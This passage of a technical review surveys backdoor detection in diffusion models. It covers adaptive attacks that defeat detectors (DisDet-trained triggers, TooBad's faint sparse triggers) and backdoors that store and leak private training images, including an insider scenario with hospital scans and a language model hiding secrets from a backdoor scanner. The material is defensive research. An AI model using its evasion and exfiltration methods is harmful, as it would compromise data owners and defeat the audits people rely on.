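BackdoorDM has no large set of clean models, so it cannot give a false positive rate for screening checkpoints. It also leaves out dataset screening, weight statistics, UFID and Diff-Cleanse. Its fixed target is a cartoon cat, not a private training image. A limited search found no newer diffusion benchmark that fills these gaps, though one may exist.

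### Replications and larger models

Most other replications are the baseline comparisons in the previous two sections. Their results conflict, so they cannot settle which detector is best.

Researchers have tested detectors of prompt triggers on the larger models SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but those detectors classify prompts rather than whole models. Detectors that check whole diffusion models for noise triggers have been tested mainly on CIFAR-10, CelebA and CelebA-HQ. *Backdoor Sentinel* also reports removing four backdoors from SDXL, with attack success rates at or near zero afterwards. A removal test starts with models known to be backdoored, so it doesn't measure a false positive rate.

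TrojAI's results are a reason not to extrapolate from small models. With the dataset and trigger held constant, weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. According to the report, this may be because a large network has more room to hide small changes, but larger models also supply more features, which require more training examples. Trigger inversion remained more effective as models grew, but required more computation. Methods also transferred poorly between domains such as images and text, so these findings may not apply to diffusion models.

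### Combining several checks

An auditor with several weak checks can flag a model when any of them raises an alarm, or only when all of them do. If any alarm is enough, the combined false positive rate is at most the sum of the individual rates, however the errors are related. Five checks at 1 per cent each therefore have a combined rate of no more than 5 per cent.

Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, but by how much depends on whether the checks make the same mistakes. For two checks with the same false positive rate f, and a correlation φ between their false alarms, the chance that both flag a clean model is:

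f² + φf(1 − f)

With f at 5 per cent and no correlation, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.25 per cent, or about 25 of the 9,990 clean checkpoints. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 1.7 per cent, or about 167. If the checks always err together, it stays at 5 per cent and the second check adds nothing. An unusual but clean adapter could easily cause such a correlation by having both a large weight update and outputs that all look alike.

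Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of backdoors would together miss 1 per cent if their errors were independent. But UFID and T2IShield both have trouble detecting EvilEdit because it changes only one object, so their misses probably overlap.

The auditor can avoid assuming independence by calibrating the combination as a single detector. Khilar's method does this with scores from several layers. It converts each score to a number of standard deviations above the clean average, and takes the highest:

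Z = max over layers of (score − clean mean) / clean standard deviation

It then computes the same maximum for clean models and compares the suspect's Z with those values. Correlation between the layers affects the suspect and the clean models equally. The same procedure would work for a weight statistic, a trigger search and an image test if the auditor runs all three on every clean model.

Calibrating the threshold still requires enough clean models. Khilar calibrates on differences between pairs of clean models. Five models give ten pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each model appears in four of them. Taking the maximum across checks can also let a noisy check hide the signal from a better one. Khilar tried to correct for this by dividing each layer's score by the highest value a clean model produced there, but recovery of ordinary triggers fell from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8, partly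 because that highest value differed two- to threefold between clean models.

Lelle combined a weight statistic with a test on probe texts. When none of the texts resembled the trigger, the probe test caught 83 to 87 per cent of the poisoned adapters, and the weight statistic caught the rest. Neither check flagged any of the clean adapters, but with only four tested, that result is consistent with a combined false positive rate as high as 53 per cent. On the larger 7B model, the weight statistic largely failed, so an auditor would have had to rely almost entirely on the probe test.

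Running a fast check first can greatly reduce computation. In the sharing-site example, a check with a 5 per cent false positive rate would leave about 509 checkpoints for trigger inversion. At TERD's 11 minutes for a small BadDiffusion model, inversion would take about 93 hours instead of about 1,800. But because the first check selects these checkpoints, inversion may have a higher false positive rate on them than on clean models in general. The auditor has to measure that rate on clean models that the first check has flagged.

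## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

Most of the attackers in the previous sections did not try to evade a particular detector, but a real attacker could. For example, An and colleagues published Elijah's code, so an attacker can run it on a backdoored checkpoint before uploading it. An adaptive test measures how often a detector still works when the attacker has designed the backdoor to evade it.

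### What makes a test credible

In a credible adaptive test, the attacker knows the detector's statistic and threshold. Keeping the threshold secret would add little protection, because an attacker can estimate it by scoring clean models. The attacker optimises against the statistic and may accept a less reliable backdoor to lower the chance of detection. The evaluator keeps the false positive rate fixed and reports the detection rate and the attack success rate at several strengths of evasion.

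If a is the attack success rate and d the detection rate, a rough measure of what the attacker gains is:

undetected success = a(1 − d)

The figures below are invented.

| Effort spent on evasion | Attack success | Detection rate | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| Some | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| More | 70% | 20% | 56% |
| Most | 5% | 2% | 5% |

The third row shows that an attacker who accepts a success rate 28 percentage points lower can get past this detector most of the time. An evaluator who reported only the last row would wrongly conclude that evasion destroys the backdoor.

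The detection rate against a single attempt can also be too optimistic. An attacker with a copy of the detector can train several backdoored models and publish one that passes. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of n models passes is:

1 − dⁿ

With a detection rate of 95 per cent and 20 models, this chance is 64 per cent.

These conditions matter most when a detector passes the test, because a weak attacker may have missed a way to evade it. A successful attack proves that evasion is possible, even if the attacker never optimised against the detector's score.

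### Elijah's test of itself

An and colleagues describe two adaptive attacks on Elijah. In the first, the attacker trained the backdoor while applying the loss that Elijah uses to remove backdoors. The backdoor failed to form, which they had expected because the two goals contradict each other.

The one-pixel example from the section on trigger inversion shows the contradiction. With a planted trigger of 8, a BadDiffusion backdoor requires the network's average output to be 4, half the trigger. Elijah's removal loss pushes that average to 0, as if the trigger were absent. The average can't be both 4 and 0, so any training run must end at one of those values or somewhere between them.

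In the second attack, the attacker trained the first step of generation only on clean data and planted the backdoor in the later steps. Elijah's search examines only the first step. This attack also failed, because the first step did not pass on the shifted noise that the later steps were trained on.

An and colleagues give no figures for either attack. They do not report how strongly the attacker weighted the removal loss, or whether a lower weight left a backdoor that worked some of the time. They describe only the case in the last row of the invented table.

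The first attack was also harder than necessary because it required the backdoor to survive Elijah's removal loss. To evade detection, an attacker only needs Elijah to classify the backdoored model as clean. This can happen if the search returns a pattern that does not work, or if the images made with that pattern are too varied or too noisy. Neither attack optimised against the uniformity score or the total variation, the two measures Elijah uses to classify a model. The tests therefore show that two ways of hiding a backdoor failed, but not that Elijah's detection score is hard to evade.

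In the comparison on difficult triggers, Elijah detected only 8 to 25 per cent of backdoors, even though the attacker had not optimised the attack to evade it.

### DisDet: checking the starting noise

Sui, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *DisDet*, ran a more informative test on a detector of their own. DisDet checks one starting noise at a time, so it would suit a company that lets customers supply the noise. It sorts the noise values into 50 bins and compares the resulting histogram with that of ordinary Gaussian noise:

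D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the input's values in bin i, and qᵢ is the share for ordinary noise. Even clean noise scores a little above zero, because a limited number of values never fills the bins exactly as expected. DisDet therefore flags an input only if it scores more than three standard deviations above the clean average. For CIFAR-10 the threshold is:

0.031 + 3 × 0.012 = 0.067

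The CelebA threshold is lower, at 0.016, because its larger images contain more values and so give a steadier histogram. About 99.8 per cent of clean inputs pass on each dataset.

The early triggers scored far above these thresholds. A Hello Kitty picture blended into the noise by TrojDiff scored 0.183 on CIFAR-10 and 0.165 on CelebA, and BadDiffusion's glasses trigger scored 0.269 and 0.260. DisDet caught all inputs with these triggers, and each check took about a thousandth of a second. It caught 90.4 per cent of inputs with a TrojDiff patch trigger, which changes only part of the noise.

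Filtering the noise degrades ordinary images much more than checking it does. Smoothing reduced the success rate of a TrojDiff backdoor from 100 to 5 per cent, but it raised the FID of ordinary images from 4.59 to 30.86, compared with 4.63 for DisDet, which checks the noise. Smoothing does this damage because it makes neighbouring values similar, and the model has not learned to generate from noise like that.

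### Triggers trained to pass DisDet

Sui and colleagues then attacked DisDet themselves by training a trigger to lower its score. This meets the main conditions for a credible test, because the attacker knew the score and the threshold and optimised directly against the score. They had already published a first version of *DisDet*, including this attack, in February 2024.

| Model and target | Detection rate, fixed trigger | Detection rate, trained trigger | Attack success, fixed trigger | Attack success, trained trigger |
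|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a class | 100% | 0.1% | 90.1% | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-10, one image | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 99.9% |
| CelebA, a class | 100% | 0.2% | 96.9% | 85.9% |
| CelebA, one image | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 99.8% |

The attack success rates for the fixed trigger come from TrojDiff and were measured without a detector. The trained trigger lowered the success rate by 8 to 11 percentage points when the target was a class, and by almost nothing when it was a single image. The quality of ordinary images did not suffer. On CIFAR-10, the FID was 4.44 for the backdoored model with a class target and 4.60 for the clean model.

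DisDet's detection rate on the trained triggers is about the same as its false positive rate, so a flag provides no evidence of a trigger. A stricter threshold makes the detector worse, because noise with the trained trigger scored lower on average than clean noise on CIFAR-10 (0.025 against 0.031). When Sui and colleagues lowered the threshold to one standard deviation above the clean average, the detector rejected 16 per cent of clean inputs but only 2.5 per cent of triggered ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the AUROC is about 0.33, well below chance.

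An attacker can also make an ordinary trigger fainter. Sui and colleagues measured this trade-off with the threshold set at the average clean score. The success rates in the table appear to include only inputs that pass the check, so the last column shows them divided by the pass rate.

| Trigger | Inputs that pass | Attack success | Success among inputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, faintest | 76.6% | 36.5% | 48% |
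| Fixed, second faintest | 59.3% | 48.6% | 82% |
| Fixed, third faintest | 4.5% | 3.7% | 82% |
| Fixed, strongest | 0% | 0% | – |
| Trained | 80.0% | 64.0% | 80% |

The trained trigger passed DisDet most often, but the second faintest fixed trigger passed almost half the time without being optimised against it. A threshold at the clean average would reject roughly half of all ordinary noise, so no company could use it. The faint fixed triggers would pass more often at the normal, more lenient threshold.

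### What the histogram leaves out

DisDet fails because a histogram records how common each value is but not where it occurs. Shuffling all the values in an input leaves its score unchanged. A fixed pattern can therefore pass if its values, combined with the fresh noise, have the right overall distribution. The trained trigger did not have to be faint, because its values grew larger on average during training while its score fell.

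A different check, which compares inputs with each other, could therefore still detect the trigger, because inputs that carry the same fixed pattern are correlated. If the pattern accounts for half of the variance in each input, the correlation between two triggered inputs is about 0.5. For two independent draws of noise with 3,072 values, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the correlation is usually within 0.04 of zero.

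A company could check each new input against earlier ones for repeats, but this is untested and could raise false alarms. Sui and colleagues suggest that customers may save a particular starting noise because they like the picture it produces, and these customers would send identical inputs for an innocent reason. The check would also miss the first use of a trigger.

Most services have a simpler remedy, since they can generate all the starting noise themselves. A customer then cannot insert a noise trigger, provided nobody has tampered with the hardware or the random number generator. Sui and colleagues concede that their assumptions about the attacker may seem impractical at present. They also conclude that future defences should not rely on this score.

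DisDet is of little use to someone auditing a downloaded checkpoint, because they already know their own test noise is clean. They need a method that searches for the trigger, such as Elijah or TERD, and DisDet did not test its trained trigger against either.

### Invisible triggers in 2024

Li, Ma and Cheng (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, trained triggers too faint for a person to notice. On CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the mean squared error between the outputs and the target image was 0.003. The backdoored model's FID was 11.76, compared with 12.80 for the clean model. On CelebA-HQ, at a poisoning rate of 30 per cent, the error was 0.005.

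They report that Elijah was "entirely ineffective" against the attack. Fine-tuning on clean data, pruning suspicious neurons and limiting the range of values during generation also failed to remove the backdoor. The attack was designed to be invisible rather than to evade Elijah's score, so this was not a full adaptive test.

TERD might pass a model with a faint trigger even after recovering the trigger exactly, because such a trigger hardly moves the noise from its normal distribution. Elijah judges the images, so an exact recovery would expose the backdoor, but it has trouble finding a faint trigger.

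Invisibility to a person does not imply that a statistical test will fail. In one version of the attack, each input gets its own trigger, drawn at random around a common centre. As Li and colleagues define it, this adds a second draw of Gaussian noise to the first and so doubles the variance. DisDet's score for such an input would be about:

(2 − 1 − ln 2) / 2 = 0.15

That is more than twice its CIFAR-10 threshold, so the check that the trained trigger evades would probably catch this one.

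Li and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a model that edits pictures according to a text instruction. The trigger was a faint change to the input picture, and it made the model output the target image regardless of the instruction. In an editing model, a trigger can therefore be in the input picture as well as in the starting noise or the prompt, but Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion search only the noise.

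A company can also use this method legitimately, by planting a backdoor in its model as a watermark and later triggering it in a suspected copy to show that the model was copied. In Li and colleagues' tests, the average error from the target was 0.026 for the watermarked model and 0.452 for an unmarked one. An auditor who finds a working trigger should therefore ask the publisher about it before concluding that the model is malicious.

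### TooBad

The most damaging results for trigger inversion come from *TooBad* (Truong and Le, June 2026). Truong and Le also developed PureDiffusion, the strongest of the three detectors, so they knew it in detail. TooBad chooses a trigger that already pushes a clean model towards the target, which leaves less for the backdoor training to change. It also keeps the trigger faint and restricts it to a small share of the noise values.

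The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10. UIBDiffusion is a 2025 attack that also uses faint triggers.

| Poisoning rate | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 2% | 1% | 2% | 94% |
| 3% | 3% | 7% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 0.2 per cent is 100 images. On a latent model trained on CelebA-HQ, TooBad succeeded 98 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. Score-based models were harder to attack, with success rates of 69 per cent at a poisoning rate of 25 per cent and 98 per cent at a poisoning rate of 50 per cent.

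TooBad uses VillanDiffusion's changed training process, so contributing 100 images to another person's dataset would not be enough to carry out the attack. This weakens Truong and Le's argument that low poisoning rates make the attack more realistic because attackers can usually alter only a small part of the training data. The low rate matters more for speed, since TooBad reached a success rate of nearly 100 per cent within five passes through the data at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. If less training also means a smaller change to the weights, weight inspection may become harder, but Truong and Le did not test this.

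They then ran three detectors on the backdoored models. The table gives the detection rates, including those for versions of TooBad with one of its two restrictions removed.

| Detector | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad, trigger not kept faint | TooBad, trigger not kept sparse | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | 14.8% | 0% | 10.2% | 3.3% | 0% |
| TERD | 86.2% | 0% | 76.7% | 12.0% | 0% |
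| PureDiffusion | 100% | 0% | 100% | 14.1% | 0% |

None of the detectors caught any TooBad or UIBDiffusion model. Faintness explains most of the evasion. PureDiffusion caught every TooBad model when faintness was removed, but only 14 per cent when sparsity was removed instead. Evading detection did not lower TooBad's success rate, which was 3 percentage points higher than VillanDiffusion's at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent.

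Elijah's result says less than the other two, because in this set-up it already missed most of the VillanDiffusion models.

#### Problems with the detection figures

The accuracies published alongside these detection rates are hard to explain. PureDiffusion was 100 per cent accurate on the VillanDiffusion models, so if the test included any clean models, it flagged none of them. With the same clean models and threshold, it should then have scored above zero on TooBad, but its accuracy there was 0 per cent. However, Elijah's accuracy on VillanDiffusion, 32.2 per cent, is higher than its detection rate, which suggests that the test did include clean models. Truong and Le give no separate false positive rate that would settle the question.

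The size of the recovered patterns raises another difficulty. For TooBad, the pattern that TERD recovered was at an average distance of about 40 from the planted trigger. The planted trigger is faint, so the recovered pattern must be large. Spread over 3,072 values, a pattern of that size has a mean KL divergence of about 0.2, roughly seven times that of the corner patch in the earlier TERD example. TERD is supposed to flag such patterns, because according to Mo and colleagues its search ends near zero on clean models.

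TERD could still have missed the TooBad models if its searches on clean models also ended far from zero in this test, because that would have raised the threshold. In that case, part of the failure would be due to calibration rather than the attack. Another group should repeat the test and report the results for clean models separately. Until then, auditors should assume that a faint noise trigger can evade all three detectors.

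The comparison leaves out Diff-Cleanse, which might do better against faint triggers because it relies on the images instead of the pattern's size. Repeating the search from several random starts might also help Elijah and PureDiffusion. Both ideas need their own adaptive tests, since an attacker could respond to them too.

### The tests side by side

The table compares the tests on noise triggers. "Before" refers to an ordinary attack and "after" to the evasive one.

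| Detector and test | What the attacker knew | What the attack optimised | Detection rate, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah, An and colleagues' first attack | The whole method | Elijah's removal loss | No figures | The backdoor did not form |
| Elijah, An and colleagues' second attack | The whole method | Clean behaviour at the step Elijah searches | No figures | The backdoor did not form |
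| Elijah, Li and colleagues | The published method | A faint trigger | Described as ineffective | No comparable figures |
| DisDet, CIFAR-10, class target | Score and threshold | DisDet's score | 100% → 0.1% | 90% → 82% |
| DisDet, CIFAR-10, one image | Score and threshold | DisDet's score | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.9% |
| Elijah, TooBad | The published method | A faint, sparse trigger | 14.8% → 0% | 96% → 99% at 10% poisoning |
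| TERD, TooBad | The published method | A faint, sparse trigger | 86.2% → 0% | 96% → 99% at 10% poisoning |
| PureDiffusion, TooBad | Every detail, as its developers | A faint, sparse trigger | 100% → 0% | 96% → 99% at 10% poisoning |

Only the DisDet attack optimised against the detector's own score. The other successful attacks worked by making the trigger faint, which suggests that these detectors depend heavily on triggers that are easy to see. An attacker who also trained against the uniformity score or the KL divergence would have at least as many ways to evade detection.

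For dataset checks, the closest equivalent to a test against an informed attacker is SilentBadDiffusion, which filtered its poisoned data with the same kind of similarity score that an auditor would use.

### Detectors of prompt triggers

TooBad's results do not carry over to UFID, NaviT2I, TNC-Detect and SET when they check prompts, because a faint change to the noise is irrelevant to those checks. IBA, the attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger, provides some indirect evidence about these detectors. NaviT2I did little better than chance against it, which is a serious weakness even if IBA's designers never trained against NaviT2I's score.

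SET did better, but IBA is not an adaptive test of SET. IBA already existed when SET's developers chose it for their comparison, so it was probably not designed to evade SET. An attacker who knows SET could train against its response to the five scaling factors, and the IBA result does not show how well SET would detect such an attack.

Anyone relying on one of these four detectors should apply the same criteria to any adaptive test its developers report. For prompt triggers, the test should also include object swaps such as EvilEdit's, because these already leave weak signals, so an attacker would have less to hide.

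## Checking a trained model for stored private images

Most of the backdoors described so far make a model produce content supplied by the attacker, whereas a data-leaking backdoor reveals the owner's private data. Suppose a hospital employee is allowed to train models on patient scans but not to copy them. The employee can alter the training so that the model stores the scans, wait for the hospital to release the model, and then retrieve each scan with a secret trigger. This kind of backdoor is harder to audit because the model may have hundreds of triggers instead of one, and every target looks like the pictures the model is supposed to generate.

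### What models leak without an attacker

Diffusion models memorise some training images even without a backdoor. *Responsible Diffusion*, a 2025 survey of safety in diffusion models, credits Carlini and colleagues with the first demonstration. They chose prompts for Stable Diffusion, generated 500 images for each, and filtered the results for likely copies. Models that take no prompt seem to leak less, although a later method extracts images from them too.

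Fine-tuned checkpoints are a closer comparison, because people train them on small sets of images and share them widely. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2025) presents FineXtract, which exaggerates the difference between the noise estimates of a checkpoint and those of the pretrained model it came from. This pushes generation towards whatever the fine-tuning added. FineXtract then clusters the generated images and selects the most likely originals. In most cases it recovered about 20 per cent of the fine-tuning images, and it also worked on real checkpoints from Hugging Face.

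Diffusion models can memorise training images even when nobody has planted a backdoor, so finding a training image in a model's output is not evidence of one. In ordinary memorisation, nobody chooses which images the model keeps, and those images can appear without a secret input. A planted image should appear reliably with one unusual input and rarely, if ever, without it.

### DataStealing

In *DataStealing*, Gan, Miao and Yang (2024) studied planted images in federated learning, which lets several parties train one model without pooling their data. In each round, every party (a client) trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends the weight changes to a server, which combines them and sends back the new model. Gan and colleagues simulated five clients, one of them malicious, and assumed that the server would release the finished model. The malicious client tried to store 1,000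 private images on CIFAR-10, 500 on CelebA and 50 on LSUN Bedroom.

The attack extends TrojDiff's noise trigger from one pattern to many. Each trigger consists of small patches at two positions on a grid, and each pair of positions retrieves one image. A grid of 225 positions gives 25,200 pairs, far more than the attacker needs.

#### Reading the reconstruction error

Gan and colleagues measured the leak by generating 20 images from different noise for each trigger and calculating the mean squared error between them and the private image. A lower error means a closer copy. Before the attack, the error on CIFAR-10 was 0.1428, because the model's outputs were unrelated to the private images.

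An error of half that size need not mean that anything leaked. If x and y are unrelated images from a collection with average x̄ and variance V, then:

E‖x − y‖² = 2V, but E‖x − x̄‖² = V

A model that produced the same grey blur for every trigger would have an error of about 0.07 on CIFAR-10. Only errors well below that show that the model has stored individual images.

The other measure was FID, which shows whether the stored images have damaged ordinary generation. It was 6.24 on CIFAR-10 before the attack.

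#### Poisoned data and manipulated updates

In the simplest attack, which Gan and colleagues call data poisoning, the malicious client trained on both ordinary images and trigger-image pairs, then sent its update unaltered. When the server simply averaged the clients' updates, the error fell only to 0.1226, probably because the other four clients' updates diluted the backdoor. Like other noise triggers, the triggers in this attack require control of the client's training program.

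The stronger attack also manipulated the update, restricting the backdoor to the more important weights and adjusting the size of the change according to whether the server seemed to accept it. The error fell to 0.0117, and FID rose to 12.93. On CelebA the error was 0.0082, while FID rose only from 6.00 to 7.00. A buyer who did not know the clean model's score would have no reason to suspect a score of 7.00.

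### Comparing the clients' updates

The server has evidence that nobody else will have later, because it sees each client's update before combining them. Gan and colleagues tested five defences that use this evidence:

- Krum keeps only the update that lies closest to its neighbours.
- Multi-Krum selects several such updates and averages them.
- Foolsgold gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously similar to one another.
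- RFA replaces the average with a form of median, which limits the influence of an extreme update.
- Multi-metrics judges updates by several measures of distance at once.

The table gives the reconstruction error for the stronger attack when the clients held different mixtures of images. A higher error means a better defence.

| Server's method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | LSUN Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
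| Before the attack | 0.1428 | 0.1507 | 0.2594 |
| Plain averaging | 0.0117 | 0.0082 | 0.0544 |
| Krum | 0.0861 | 0.0367 | 0.1634 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.1271 | 0.1312 | 0.1131 |
| Foolsgold | 0.0129 | 0.0103 | 0.0554 |
| RFA | 0.1233 | 0.1029 | 0.1162 |
| Multi-metrics | 0.0328 | 0.0104 | 0.0623 |

On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum and RFA kept the error high, but Foolsgold and Multi-metrics did not. Foolsgold looks for groups of colluding clients, so it probably works poorly against a single attacker. Krum may have done poorly on CelebA because it keeps only one update per round, so the honest clients contribute nothing whenever it chooses the attacker's update.

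When Gan and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with the data divided in two other ways, the same defences succeeded and the same ones failed. With ten clients instead of five, the error under plain averaging was still only 0.0177.

A high average error does not prove that every image was safe. Multi-Krum's average of 0.1271 on CIFAR-10 would also result if 12 per cent of the private images, or 120, had leaked as much as they did under plain averaging and the rest had not leaked at all. On LSUN Bedroom, the errors for Multi-Krum and RFA are slightly below half the starting value. A blurred average would produce about the same errors, so we can't tell from them whether individual images leaked.

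The attack used also affects how effective a defence looks. In a cruder attack, the client sent an update five times its normal size. Multi-Krum blocked this attack completely on CIFAR-10, with an error of 0.1426. Under Foolsgold, the cruder attack ruined the model, raising FID to 460, whereas the stronger attack stored the images and left the generator working.

#### Longer training

Multi-Krum's protection did not last when Gan and colleagues extended the main CIFAR-10 test from 300 rounds to 1,500. The error fell to 0.0088, with an FID of 8.55. The longer training helped the attacker store the images and also reduced the damage to ordinary ones.

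The server had an early warning, because the malicious updates at first lay about 6.7 times as far from the average honest update as the honest ones did. The gap closed only as the attack adjusted itself. A server that kept a record of rejected updates might have excluded the client before its updates began to pass, but Gan and colleagues did not test this. They suggest that the server could also look for outliers among individual weight changes, because the attack greatly magnifies a few of them to find out whether its update was accepted.

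Limiting the size of every update would also interfere with this feedback, but it would make the generated images much worse. When Gan and colleagues limited updates during the initial training, FID was 80.82 instead of 6.24 (lower is better).

#### Fading after the attacker leaves

The model gradually lost the stored images after the attacker left. After about 100 rounds of training on clean data, the reconstruction error had risen above 0.1, higher than a blurred average would give, so most of the images probably could no longer be recovered. Gan and colleagues suggest further clean training as a defence. But each of the five clients trained on 10,000 images per round, so 100 rounds equalled about 100 passes through a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, and a short fine-tune would be much less effective.

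A buyer with only one finished checkpoint can run this extra training but cannot compare updates, because the file contains only the combined result of all the updates. The publisher can also keep the model private and release only images generated from starting noise that the publisher chose.

### Memory backdoors in other networks

Networks not designed to generate images can also store them. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that links each stored item to an index, so an attacker can retrieve the items in order. An image classifier has too few outputs to return a whole image, so it returns one small piece per query.

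The table shows how much three classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 could store. SSIM (structural similarity) measures how closely the recovered pictures match the originals, where 1 means identical.

| Classifier | Images stored | SSIM | Accuracy without backdoor | Accuracy with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 100 | 0.827 | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| VGG-16 | 200 | 0.719 | 65.2% | 63.3% |
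| Vision transformer | 2,000 | 0.977 | 71.4% | 61.9% |
| Vision transformer | 5,000 | 0.915 | 71.4% | 62.2% |

The transformer stored far more than the other two but lost over nine percentage points of accuracy, a drop that someone who knew the expected accuracy might notice. A model that outlines regions in brain scans stored its entire dataset of about 3,000 images, with a loss of 4.2 per cent on its main task. Luzon and colleagues suggest that networks which turn one image into another are especially vulnerable. A diffusion model's denoising network is of this kind, so it may also be able to store many images.

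They also fine-tuned a language model with 783 million parameters to store 10,000 programming examples. GPT-4o classified 96 per cent of the recovered programs as equivalent to the originals. The fine-tuned model's score on its ordinary programming task fell only from 31 to 28 per cent.

Their detector measures the entropy of each classifier input or output and flags values far from normal. For the more visible of their two trigger designs, the AUROC was at least 0.99 on both inputs and outputs. For the design that hides the trigger inside an ordinary picture, the AUROC was 0.55 to 0.59 on inputs but 0.97 to 1.00 on outputs, because the classifier outputs a piece of an image, which looks nothing like class scores.

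This test flags extraction queries as they happen. A buyer cannot use it to check whether a model contains stored images, because the buyer does not know what to query. Checking outputs would probably fail on diffusion models anyway, since a stolen photograph would look like a normal output.

### Storage that leaves the starting noise normal

DataStealing's triggers change the starting noise, which gives detectors something to look for. Three other methods avoid that.

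Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hiding Images in Diffusion Models by Editing Learned Score Functions*, stored an image at a single denoising step. The secret key is the step number and a seed that produces one sample of ordinary Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, the altered model had an FID of 4.77, compared with 4.79 for the original and 6.88 for a model in which they hid an image using BadDiffusion. The method has so far stored up to four images at once, much less than DataStealing.

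The noise in this key follows the normal distribution, so Elijah and TERD have no shift to recover, and DisDet's histogram would show nothing unusual. Ordinary generation would almost never draw the exact noise in the key. However, the edit makes low-rank changes to selected layers, and an auditor who has the original model might be able to see them.

Huang, Son and Xiong (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, hid images using the step number, an input to the denoising network that normally lies between 0 and 1,000. They trained one network to generate CIFAR-10 pictures at the normal numbers, handwritten digits at numbers shifted by 1,000, and pictures of clothing at numbers shifted by 2,000. In a separate test with an attacker's target image, the network produced the target about 99 per cent of the time at shifted numbers and at most 0.4 per cent of the time at normal ones. These experiments hid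 a target image and whole categories of picture rather than a large set of individual private photographs.

A trigger search that uses only normal step numbers would miss this backdoor. Huang and colleagues propose that the software check whether the network receives the step number that the sampler issued, but they did not test this. For a downloaded checkpoint, the auditor could run the network at shifted step numbers. In their experiments, shifted ranges with no assigned dataset produced only noise, with an FID above 350, so recognisable pictures from a shifted range would be suspicious. They describe the numbers from 1,000 to 10,000 as unused, which leaves only about nine separate ranges to try. This check is also untested, and an attacker could choose numbers beyond 10,000.

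#### Images written directly into the weights

The third method needs no trigger. Thellier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement*, compressed medical images into short lists of numbers, used these as some of a network's initial weights, and then trained the network normally. Someone with the key can read the numbers back from the trained network's file and reconstruct the images with a separate decoder.

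The experiments used networks for classifying and outlining medical images, not diffusion models. A 30-megabyte model held 1,641 images in about a tenth of its weights, or up to 99 brain MRI volumes in nearly all of its weights. The reconstructions were approximate but anatomically recognisable.

No input makes such a network display the stored images, so trigger inversion and image tests cannot find them. Inspecting the weights is more likely to work, but the compression is designed to match the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of ordinary initial weights. Thellier and colleagues compared the weight distributions of altered and clean models using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the dataset. In the test without the matching, it rose from 0.02 to 0.18. They do not report the divergence between two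 clean models from separate training runs, so it is unclear whether an auditor could distinguish 0.06 from normal variation.

Cleaning the weights is also difficult. *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, proposed a form of fine-tuning to destroy hidden data and noted that no previous work had specifically evaluated such remedies. Against the 2026 attack, this fine-tuning only reduced the SSIM of the recovered brain scans from 0.83 to 0.68.

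Reordering the neurons may work better. If a publisher shuffles the neurons in one layer and rearranges the next layer's weights to match, the network computes the same function, but the stored numbers are no longer in the order the attacker expects. Thellier and colleagues recommend studying this kind of defence. It would not stop DataStealing, because its triggers depend on the function the network computes, which reordering leaves unchanged.

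### The search for a direct test

A search limited to arXiv found no study that ran a diffusion backdoor detector, such as Elijah, TERD or PureDiffusion, on a model built to store many private images, though one may exist elsewhere. Gan and colleagues tested only defences that compare client updates.

The closest test was on language models. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes compromised training software that hides secrets, such as the settings used in training, inside a model. It reports results from BAIT, a scanner that tries to reconstruct the text a backdoor would produce and flags models that score above 0.85. BAIT classified every altered model as benign. One altered model scored lower (0.438) than its clean counterpart (0.466).

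This result suggests that a good backdoor scanner can miss a model that carries secret data. It is weak evidence about diffusion models, because training settings take up much less space than a thousand pictures, and the hiding method was designed to preserve the model's normal outputs.

### Which signals would probably remain

The conclusions below about whether the existing detectors would find DataStealing's images are therefore inferred from how those detectors work, and an experiment could overturn any of them.

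Storing a thousand unrelated pictures probably requires a larger weight change than linking one trigger to one picture, so the norm of that change should be more informative. Measures of how concentrated the change is could become misleading. In a single linear layer, linking k independent triggers to k independent responses requires an update of rank k, so the update would look spread out, and a detector that flags concentrated updates might rank the model as unusually safe. Both measurements also need a clean base model for comparison, which a buyer would not have if the clients had trained the model from scratch.

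#### Searching for one trigger among many

Having more triggers in a model could make trigger inversion easier, because the auditor needs to find only one of them to expose the model. But triggers that share a patch lead to different images, so gradient descent could settle on a blend of several triggers that retrieves none of those images. PureDiffusion's multi-target test used three targets, which is little evidence of how the method would perform with a thousand.

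The patches are fairly easy to see. On CIFAR-10, each trigger has two patches of 3 by 3 pixels, which together cover 18 of the image's 1,024 pixels. TooBad's results suggest that such sparse triggers are hard to find mainly when they are also faint.

TERD's test would have a weaker signal to detect in the recovered pattern. If the two patches each add 1 to the noise, the mean KL divergence is 0.009 and its variance is 0.004, each less than a third of its value for the 8 by 8 corner patch in the earlier example.

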